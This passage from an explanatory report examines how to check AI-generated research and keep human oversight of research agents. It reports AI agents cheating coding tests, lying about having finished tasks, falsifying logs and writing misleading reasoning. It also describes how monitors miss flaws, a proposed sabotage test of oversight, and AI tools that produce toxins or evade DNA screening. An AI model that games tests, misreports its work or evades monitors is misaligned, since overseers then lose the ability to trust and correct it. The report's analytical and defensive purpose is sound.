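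The formula gives no protection outside the tested conditions. Thompson's circuit, for example, failed when he heated or cooled it. Testing every condition is rarely possible. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible inputs, so testers have to choose which to try. An attacker will search the untested inputs for failures, as the amateurs who beat a superhuman Go program did.

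Tests also lose much of their value if agents use them to search for a design. Suppose a worthless design has a 1% chance of passing a test by luck. One pass is then fairly good evidence that a design works. But if agents try 150 worthless designs, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 78%

If the agents report only the winning design, a reader can't tell how weak the evidence for it is. A fresh test solves the problem, since a design that passed by luck has only a 1% chance of passing again. The test stays fresh only until someone uses its results to choose the next design, because it then becomes part of the search.

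A design has probably been fitted to its test if it scores much lower on new cases of the same kind or fails when a tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter.

An agent can also cheat deliberately. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, cites two figures that AI companies published about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Agents may cheat much less when they can succeed honestly, but people who give agents a hard problem often don't know whether it has a solution.

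### Experiments and the validation bottleneck

A physical experiment can reveal problems that a specification leaves out, because the real object follows all the laws of physics, including those the designer forgot. But physical experiments are slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that testing ideas has become the main constraint on AI-assisted science. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar argument.

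One of its examples is the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before the team published its answer, he described the problem to Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory without those results would have needed years of work to test the five hypotheses.

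In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of the agent's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. The experiment compared the choices without anyone having to settle whose reasoning was better. It involved only five drugs, and it doesn't show whether either of the two successful ones would help a patient. Google DeepMind chose both cases to illustrate its own product, so they don't show how often Co-Scientist is wrong.

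According to the essay, the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most disciplines. Laboratory robots may help, but they are expensive and suit only some fields. Google DeepMind recommends that governments fund shared experimental facilities and open existing ones to researchers who need to test AI predictions. It also wants reviewers to be able to use agents for their more objective tasks, such as finding errors.

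Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on AI proofs, expects breakthroughs to arrive faster than people can review them, even in mathematics, where a computer can check proofs. He calls this "proof indigestion". He thinks automatic checking should combine the certainty of Lean with the flexibility of ordinary language. The Navier–Stokes case shows why this will be difficult, because somebody still has to check that the formal and written versions match.

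The bottleneck in experiments provides some protection against a risky design, but only if people wait for the results before releasing it.

### What experts add

Expert judgement ranks below experiment because experts can all be wrong about the same thing. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

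But every stronger method depends on experts to decide what a theorem should say, which conditions to test or what an experiment should measure. The Yang–Mills proof had passed Lean's check before the physicists noticed that the theorem was too weak. An organisation that replaced its experts with automatic checks would lose the people most likely to notice that the checks were testing the wrong thing.

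Experts can judge only what they are able and willing to read. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read a manuscript about one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. Neither reaction shows that the mathematics is wrong, but such manuscripts can remain unchecked even though plenty of people have the right training.

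### What other AI systems add

AI checkers can read far more than experts can, but a verdict without supporting reasoning is of little use. According to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check one of OpenAI's more striking results, and the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. One AI system had produced a proof and another had rejected it, and she had no way to tell which was right.

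Bastounis and colleagues got a more useful answer from GPT-6 Astra when they asked it to compare one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code. In under four minutes it identified the equation in the paper, the corresponding lines of code, and the difference between four derivatives and five. A mathematician can look up both places and see whether the model is right. The agents in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment also checked papers far better when they ran the code than when they only read the text. Organisations should therefore ask AI checkers for evidence that somebody can verify, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a formal proof.

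AI checkers can also improve a result before any person sees it. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs with another that looks for flaws and sends the proofs back for revision. Google DeepMind reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians held in February 2026, and that no other system did better. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its own entry was hard to establish without expert review.

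#### Errors that all the checkers miss

Using several checkers seems an obvious way to make up for the weakness of each. Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of errors, and that their misses are independent. The share of errors that gets past all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that 5% of errors are invisible to all five, perhaps because the checkers learned the same false belief, and that each checker independently misses 10% of the others. The share that gets through is

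0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05

or about 1 in 20. In a body of work with 10,000 errors, the independent checkers would most likely miss none, while those with the shared blind spot would miss about 500.

Adding checkers of the same kind barely changes the second result, since a hundred of them would still miss 500 errors. A different kind of check, such as an experiment, can help much more. If it caught 80% of the errors that the AI systems cannot detect, about 100 would remain.

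A shared blind spot is hard to detect from each checker's individual record. If a checker misses 10% of errors, its record looks the same whether no other checker misses those errors or every checker misses half of them. Agreement between checkers doesn't rule out a shared blind spot, since checkers that have one will agree that a faulty result is sound. The organisation has to find errors some other way and then see whether the checkers missed the same ones.

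Copies of one model are especially likely to share blind spots because they had the same training. Models from different companies may differ more, but those companies train on much of the same public text. Human reviewers share biases too, so replacing one AI checker with a person reduces the problem but may not remove it.

### When nobody can score the answer

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* applies this reasoning to a plan for making advanced AI safe. Under the plan, today's agents would do the research needed to align a slightly more capable generation, which would do the same for the next. At each stage, people or agents would combine the evidence to estimate the probability that the new system isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Developers would release the system if that probability was high enough.

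Such an estimate is hard to get right because developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the powerful system. The paper calls this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A fuzzy task has no clear criterion of success, although people can do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. A task is hard to supervise if people systematically misjudge the answers.

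Agents that learn from flawed judgements will make mistakes that people tend to approve. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't, so the remaining errors may be few but unusually hard to find. Some will also be unlike anything a human colleague would do. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who checked only the statistics would miss this mistake. Later agents may also make arguments using concepts that people don't have, in which case reviewers can't find the errors at all.

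Correct papers can still add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each find evidence that a new system is safe. The case looks strong if the findings are independent, but if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave, the evidence from all of them may be invalid. Nobody may have noticed the shared assumption, and such connections become harder to trace as the agents produce more papers.

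In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these, as when an experiment eventually contradicted the theory of the aether. But if someone mistakenly claims that a powerful AI system is safe, the error might be discovered only after the system is released, when the damage could be irreparable.

The argument is persuasive about what could go wrong, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. Its claim that agents' errors will be more correlated than people's is plausible, since they share so much of their training, but the paper doesn't measure the difference. Human safety research has many of the same weaknesses. Chen and colleagues' agents also repaired ten known faults in language models, and the repairs held up on a hidden test. But people already had good tests for those faults, and the argument concerns faults that nobody has good tests for.

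The argument also applies less to fields where quick, inexpensive tests can expose mistakes. If agents wrongly predict that an enzyme will break down a plastic, a laboratory will find out within weeks.

### Debate and other ways to help a weaker judge

In debate, one method of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides. The judge may not need to follow the whole argument. If the argument has a million steps, a critic can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has to assess only the one remaining step.

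Some experiments support the idea. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote passages as evidence. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% without any help to 88% with debate, and AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate also helped weak AI judges with similar reading tasks, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

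That difference matters for research agents. The judges of the stories lacked information that a good quotation could supply, whereas someone reading a very advanced proof may have every page and still be unable to follow it. Bowman and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which people answered difficult questions with an unreliable AI assistant, came closer to that situation, but it was small. All these experiments used questions with known answers, which let the researchers score the judges.

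*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives two reasons why debate may not be enough for safety research. First, some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Second, debate works best for an argument in which each step is right or wrong, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain and correlated pieces of evidence. A judge could assess every piece correctly and still combine them badly. Debate can also fail if both debaters are copies of the same model, because the critic may miss the same mistakes.

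Other methods, such as recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification, also divide a hard task into easier ones, so they face the same difficulty in combining the answers. The paper suggests reducing the amount of evidence instead. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies that captured the findings of a large body of research, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them. If the second agent succeeded, people could concentrate on the new studies. This would not expose an error that ran through all the original research, because the new studies would reproduce it.

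The paper also proposes testing review methods directly. One team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and another team would try to find them using AI. Because the organisers would know where the errors were, they could measure how many got past every reviewer, a figure that was assumed in the calculation with five checkers. The result would apply only to the kinds of error that the first team thought to plant.

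## Measuring whether human oversight keeps pace

A good method for checking results protects people only from the results they actually check. Suppose a million agents each write one report a day, and 1,000 reviewers each read five. Then

share read = 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5%

Suppose also that one report in 10,000 has a serious flaw. About 100 flawed reports then appear every day. Reviewers who pick reports at random will read one of them every two days, while about 199 others go unread. If reviewers notice the flaw only half the time, the organisation finds one every four days. Reading every report would take 200,000 reviewers.

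The 1,000 reviewers can still measure how common the flaws are. In 30 days they would read 150,000 reports, about 15 of them flawed. If they recognised all 15, they could conclude that the true rate is probably between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 18,000. Reading reports at random therefore gives a good estimate of the danger but does very little to reduce it.

The share that people read is also only a rough guide to the oversight gap, because a spelling correction needs less attention than a new training method. But it is one of the few things outsiders can measure, and two studies of software development in 2026 tracked it as AI use rose.

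### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company officially measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

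Developers who took up AI early had already been producing much more than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect. The study instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone at the company.

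Review changed just as much:

| Share of pull requests | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| Somebody merged it | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. So people can review more work than before while the amount of unreviewed work grows much faster.

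Reviewers did not get faster, either. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass its reviewers.

#### What the flat quality figures mean

None of this produced an obvious drop in quality. The merge rate fell slightly, and so did the share of pull requests that revert (undo) an earlier change. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

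These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A high merge rate means little once the company has relaxed the review that used to stop bad changes, and developers revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and developers notice half of the faults, so they revert 5% of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 20% but developers notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 5%, while the faulty changes left in the program rise from 5% to 15% of all changes.

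He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and claim only that quality did not fall suddenly. They studied a single company, where conditions were unusually favourable because it had no limit on spending for AI tools and many new programs. Their estimates of how much a developer's output rises after adopting AI range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. That uncertainty doesn't affect the fall in human review, which they counted directly.

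### Comments per line in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for a similar change in public AI projects, because the leading companies don't publish data on how closely staff read their code. They collected pull requests from 2,135 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, belonging to 224 organisations, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

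Their main measure is the number of comments human reviewers left on specific lines, per thousand lines of changed code. It covers only merged pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed. They counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, to keep long arguments from distorting the average. They ignored activity more than eight weeks after submission, so that older changes had no extra time to attract comments.

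In early 2024, reviewers left about 4.0 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes with no sign of AI use and 1.4 on changes with signs of it. Projects that were active throughout showed nearly the same decline, so the decline wasn't caused by less careful projects joining the sample.

Part of the decline in comments per line comes from pull requests getting longer. For changes without detected AI use, the published counts work out to about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.10 in June 2026, a drop of a quarter, while comments per line fell by about half. Over the same period, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600. Changes with detected AI use also received about 1.1 comments each in June 2026, but they averaged 770 lines, so they received fewer comments per line.

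Comments per line and comments per pull request both fell. Comments per line is the better measure of attention if each line could hide a fault, but comments per pull request is fairer if the extra lines are padding or automatically generated files, which Bodkin and colleagues did not exclude.

The share of pull requests that received any human review held steady at around 80% for those without detected AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but this difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. A few very busy projects probably account for the difference.

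Human review fell most sharply among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, apparently with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June share was 44%, so much of the fall happened in newer or less active projects. These accounts resemble fleets of research agents more than ordinary developers do, although Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much AI they used.

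The data can't show that AI caused the decline in comments. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the 17% of pull requests with detected AI use is a minimum, and the comparison group must also contain AI-written code. Reviewers may also write fewer comments because an automated reviewer has already found the simple mistakes, and some may read every line without leaving a comment.

#### Conflicting evidence on review

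Some researchers have found that people pay more attention to AI-written code than to human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it covers drew more comments, on average, than pull requests from people. A study by He and colleagues found something similar at their company. Among changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

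*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

These results are compatible. Reviewers may look at a smaller share of AI-written changes but discuss the ones they review at greater length because they find them harder to judge. The average number of comments can therefore rise while the share of changes reviewed falls, so an organisation needs to record both.

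### How reviewers lose the ability to review

Reviewers who read less code may also become worse at reading it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983. When a machine takes over routine work, a person still has to watch it and step in when it fails. That person gets less practice without the routine work, but needs more skill than before because the failures that remain tend to be the difficult ones. Bodkin and colleagues cite her argument as a reason to expect the same in AI research.

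As research agents improve, reviewers will likely find serious mistakes less often and so get less practice at finding them.

#### An experiment with 52 programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this argument in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to InfoQ (2026), they recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the others had only documentation and web search. Everyone completed two programming tasks with Trio and then took a quiz on it.

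The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the group without AI on a 27-point scale, according to Engineer's Codex, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The gap was about three quarters of the standard deviation of the scores (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person with it about 70% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs.

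The AI group saved little time. Its members took a median of about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. According to InfoQ, those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

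The experiment shows that beginners can fail to acquire a skill, whereas Bainbridge was mainly concerned with experts who lose one. It covered only one session, with a chat assistant that is now old. An agent that does the whole job would leave a person less to practise on, so it could impair learning more, but Shen and Tamkin did not test that. They also do not show whether the participants would have caught up after a few weeks of working with the library.

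Even so, the result matters for the supply of future reviewers. Today's experts learned to find faults by writing and repairing code for years. If juniors hand that work to agents, a company may have enough competent reviewers now but no trained replacements in ten years.

#### What researchers at the AI companies say

Staff at the leading AI companies say that people are reading less of what the models produce and losing skills. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code any more, writes that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive, and that they increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on.

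Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff now have no real choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another copy produced. He said this was recent and thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who created the programming agent Claude Code, published a description of the steps an organisation goes through as it adopts AI. He put Anthropic at the third step, where automatic reviewers check the work and people intervene only for exceptions. The company was moving towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents.

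These are remarks by a few individuals, and Bodkin and colleagues selected them to support a proposal for audits. Nobody has measured how many researchers at these companies work this way. But the remarks fit the companies' own reports that AI writes most of their new code, and roon's account suggests the change took less than two generations of models.

### What a company could measure

Companies can learn much more about their own oversight than outsiders can. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. The three that would help most in judging whether review is keeping up are how late people discover defects, how researchers spend their time, and how much AI shapes the most important decisions.

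#### Defects found late

To track defects, a company takes a random sample of AI-made outputs, such as code changes or analyses of experiments. For each one, it records whether a person reviewed it, how thoroughly, and how much AI helped with the review. When somebody finds a defect, the company adds how serious it was and whether it came to light during review, before release or afterwards. A simple summary would be

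late share = defects found after release ÷ all defects found

Suppose a company finds 50 defects in one quarter, 10 of them after release, and 50 in the next, 25 of them after release. The share found after release has risen from 20% to 50%, which suggests that review is catching less. A revert rate like the one at He and colleagues' company would not distinguish the two quarters as clearly.

The company has to compare outputs of the same age, since defects in last month's code have had little time to appear. Reviewers also tend to choose risky changes to read, so careful review could seem to cause defects. Assigning some changes to closer review at random would solve that problem.

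Defects that nobody finds don't appear in these records. A company can estimate how many there are by planting flaws, as proposed earlier for testing review methods. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted flaws, they probably find about 60% of similar real ones. So if they also find 30 real flaws, there were probably about 50, and about 20 remain. The estimate is too low if the real flaws are harder to spot than the planted ones.

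Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take the most work of the oversight metrics they propose. Code often mixes human and AI contributions, and companies would need to label which is which. For scientific papers, experts may disagree about what counts as a defect, and some errors take years to surface.

#### Researchers' use of time

Software on researchers' computers could classify their activity, such as writing code, directing an agent or reviewing its output. The company would then report the average share of time researchers spend on each.

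Review time means little as a measure of oversight unless it is reported with the amount of output to be reviewed. Suppose researchers raise the share of their week they spend on review from 20% to 30% while their agents' output triples. The time available to review each item has halved, even though total review time has grown by half. A company that published only its total review time would appear to be taking oversight more seriously.

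Time is also an imperfect measure of attention. A tired researcher can spend an hour scrolling through an agent's work without taking much in, and researchers do some of their best thinking away from a screen. Employees may object to being tracked, though team averages would reveal less about each person.

#### AI use in high-stakes decisions

A low share of human review may be acceptable if people concentrate on the most important decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey each time a company makes such a decision, for instance whether to start a large training run, release a model or move computing power between teams. Staff would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change. They would also describe any checks on the AI's contribution.

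The survey could reveal a problem that counts of reviewed code would miss. A manager may sign every decision, so the records show full human approval, even though an AI system chose the options and wrote the case for the one the manager approved. However, the answers are subjective, and staff may protect their reputations by understating how much they relied on AI. The answers also don't show whether the decisions were good.

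Combining the metrics helps with some of these weaknesses. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI gained influence over important decisions while defects in its work became more common. They consider the survey and the time records among the most practical metrics to start with. The survey would reveal company strategy, so they suggest governments could collect the results confidentially.

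Bodkin and colleagues object that such measures often show a problem only after it has developed, and that nobody has said which values should make a company stop. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on productivity and on how often people have to intervene in agents' work, but neither publishes a measure of whether staff understand that work, or a threshold at which it would restrict its agents. The intervention rate includes cases where a researcher understood the code and found a mistake, as well as cases where the program crashed. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore question the responsible people directly, in an audit that a later section describes.

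### Whether AI monitoring can close the gap

The main counterargument is that people don't need to read everything. Agents leave more complete logs than human researchers do, an AI monitor can read all of them at any hour, and other AI systems can summarise the results. Chan and colleagues compare this to programming languages. Programmers stopped writing machine instructions long ago and now rely on a program called a compiler to produce them. This lets them build far more complex software that still does roughly what they intend.

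The invented example from the start of this section shows how much a monitor could help. Suppose the monitor reads all million reports and flags the suspicious ones for the 1,000 reviewers, who together can still read only 5,000 a day.

| Monitor | Flawed reports flagged per day | False alarms per day | Flawed reports that reviewers reach per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reviewers pick at random | – | – | 0.5 |
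| Flags 90% of flawed reports and 0.5% of sound ones | 90 | 5,000 | 88 |
| Flags 90% of flawed reports and 5% of sound ones | 90 | 50,000 | 9 |
| Flags 45% of flawed reports and 0.5% of sound ones | 45 | 5,000 | 45 |

With the best of these monitors, reviewers find about 175 times as many flawed reports as they would by picking at random. But more than 98% of the reports they read are still false alarms, so they may stop taking the alarms seriously. The false alarm rate matters as much as the monitor's ability to spot flaws, since a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound reports instead of 0.5% loses about nine tenths of the benefit.

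If each summary covers 200 reports, 5,000 summaries cover the whole day's output, and a reader can learn from them what the agents are working on. For finding flaws, though, summaries add little beyond alarms, because an AI system can mention only the flaws it noticed, and it could have flagged those reports anyway.

Simon Lermen, who works on AI safety, points out that people read a shrinking share of what AI systems produce, and the data from He and colleagues support this. But in all four rows of the table people read the same share, 0.5%, while the number of flawed reports they reach ranges from one every two days to 88 a day. Oversight can therefore improve even as the share shrinks, as long as something reliable selects what people read.

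His point becomes much stronger when nobody knows how reliable the monitor is. Even in the best case in the table, the monitor misses ten flawed reports a day, and every AI checker may miss those same reports for the same reason. To find them, people have to read some of the reports that the monitor passed. If they pick 500 of the 5,000 reports they read each day at random from that group, they will find a flawed one about every 200 days. A company could therefore lose control of a whole class of errors long before its random checks revealed the problem.

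The comparison with compilers also has limits. Programmers trust a compiler because it follows fixed rules and millions of people have used its output, so its bugs are rare. Agents choose their own methods, may act differently when they repeat a task, and sometimes cheat. People monitoring them have to check what the agents are trying to do as well as whether the program runs.

#### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

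Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and this is one of the most useful things for a monitor to read. If an agent writes that it intends to copy the answers to a test, the monitor can stop it first. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the agent will do. Chan and colleagues point out that models can produce misleading reasoning or justify an action after the fact.

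OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor. That weakens the reply, because it means monitoring doesn't automatically improve as agents do. As the last row of the table shows, if a new model's reasoning reveals its mistakes half as often, the monitor would flag 45 flawed reports a day instead of 90, and people would see the other 55 only by luck. OpenAI's finding concerns one model, though, and a later model could be easier to monitor if developers made that a goal.

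Complete logs are no guarantee either, because agents can falsify them, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face.

A company could easily overlook such a decline, because alarms may become less frequent either when agents behave better or when the monitor catches less. To tell these apart, Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's working environment, then counting how often the company's usual oversight catches it. An agent that follows an order to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves on its own, so a high detection rate would not prove that the monitor is adequate, though a low one would be a clear warning. Repeating the test with every new model would show whether monitoring had become less effective. The company should also record agents' actions, such as the files they change and the computers they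 contact, on a system the agents can't alter, so that the monitor doesn't depend on their own account of what they did.

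## Judging designs that could serve as weapons

How much harm a missed flaw causes depends on what the flawed product can do. In the last section's example, even the best monitor missed ten flawed reports a day. If those reports describe billing software, the company can repair it after customers complain, but if one describes a weapon, nobody may notice the flaw until the weapon has killed people it was not meant to target.

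### Why weapons are a harder case

Mistakes with weapons may be irreversible, whereas a doctor can stop prescribing a drug to a patient who reacts badly. Nobody can undo a missile strike on a hospital, and the country that was hit may retaliate before anyone can explain the mistake. The worst case is a weapon that spreads by itself, such as an infectious agent or a program that copies itself, because its makers lose control of it once they release it. Mistakes with some other weapons are easier to fix, since an army can recall a rifle that jams.

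Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. If each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of noticing a serious fault, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.1% with ten reviewers and 12.5% with three. Real reviewers share some blind spots, so both figures are too low, and people with security clearance at one organisation probably share more than most. Bastounis and colleagues could compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code because OpenAI had published both, but outsiders can't do that with a classified design.

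Rivalry gives countries a reason to use new weapons early. Suppose two rival countries each have a new weapon with a 10% chance of failing disastrously, and another year of testing would cut that to 2%. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4% if both wait and 19% if neither does. But each government may believe that waiting gives its rival a 20% chance of gaining a decisive lead. If it fears that outcome as much as a disaster, it will skip the testing, which would lower its own weapon's risk by only 8 percentage points. If both governments reason this way, they end up with the 19% risk.

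Secrecy worsens the rivalry, because a government that can't see a rival's progress may assume the worst. According to Jaworek, who directs the global nuclear programme at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Eric Schmidt has proposed a "no-surprise" treaty for this reason. Schmidt argued that a rival might detect a secret test and react to it.

Finally, many defences screen for known threats. A list of banned items can stop only the items on it, but a research agent is useful because it can find things that nobody has listed.

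### Three routes from research to a weapon

In deliberate weapons research, understanding the design doesn't prevent harm, because harm is the purpose. Understanding may even make the weapon more effective. Oversight can prevent unintended harm, such as an attack on the wrong target. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes a case from a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Developers in Russia had used Claude to build software for a swarm of explosive drones that coordinate with one another, and had loaded the software onto real hardware for simulations. Anthropic banned their accounts.

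People can also misuse the results of peaceful research. A reviewer who understood a result could recognise the danger before publication, but someone can misuse it knowing only that it works. The same Anthropic report describes researchers who used Claude for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Some of them tried to evade Claude's safeguards or hide the purpose of their work. These experiments can have a legitimate purpose, such as preparing for an epidemic, so it may not be clear from the request alone what the person wants.

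An agent might also gain access to a weapon that already exists, as in Schmidt's story of the runaway agent that thinks it is playing a game. The safeguard here is to keep agents away from the systems that control weapons, since there is no design to check. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that claims that agents are isolated need checking too, although reaching another company's computers is far from reaching a weapon. Schmidt told the Nuclear Threat Initiative that he had limited concern about AI in today's nuclear weapons systems because their outdated hardware is harder to hack, but he expected modernisation to remove that protection.

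An organisation can guard one route well and leave another open. For example, a drug company with no interest in weapons may isolate its agents extremely well but have no rule about who can download their results.

### Defences that look for known threats

AI design tools can produce dangerous designs that aren't on existing lists. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 candidate molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before", since the company used similar models to look for medicines every day.

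The candidates were predictions, and the researchers did not make any of them. Nobody knows how many would be as toxic as the model predicted, or how many a chemist could make. At one working day per candidate, an expert would need about 160 years to assess all 40,000. That rules out a careful human review of the whole list, but somebody with bad intentions couldn't simply work through it either.

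The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even if the treaty doesn't list it, so it already covers new molecules. But inspectors and suppliers use lists to decide what to check, so a new molecule can be illegal as a weapon and still escape their attention.

The other study tested a defence already in use. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested the code for a dangerous protein. Manufacture is a good point for a check because a computer design can't become a physical thing without it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four DNA companies to test whether the software could recognise proteins that AI had redesigned. It could not do so reliably. According to WBHM's *AI designs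 for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the test involved more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands got through.

The researchers then helped to repair the software. In a second trial, it caught 97% of the sequences that seemed most dangerous, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec. It is uncertain how dangerous the missed 3% are, because they too were computer predictions, and a redesigned protein may not work.

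The repair is real progress, and it happened because researchers tested the defence before an attacker did. But the software still works by recognising relatives of known proteins. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, an expert described the harder future task of predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous. A list of known proteins can't help with that, because somebody would have to work out what a protein does from its design, and people don't know how to do this for unfamiliar designs.

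In both studies, people rather than research agents chose the goal, ran the tools and interpreted the results. But an agent could run such tools itself, so a company whose agents work in chemistry or biology has to control which objectives they may pursue as well as what they publish.

### The legal duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that is party to the protocol and is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

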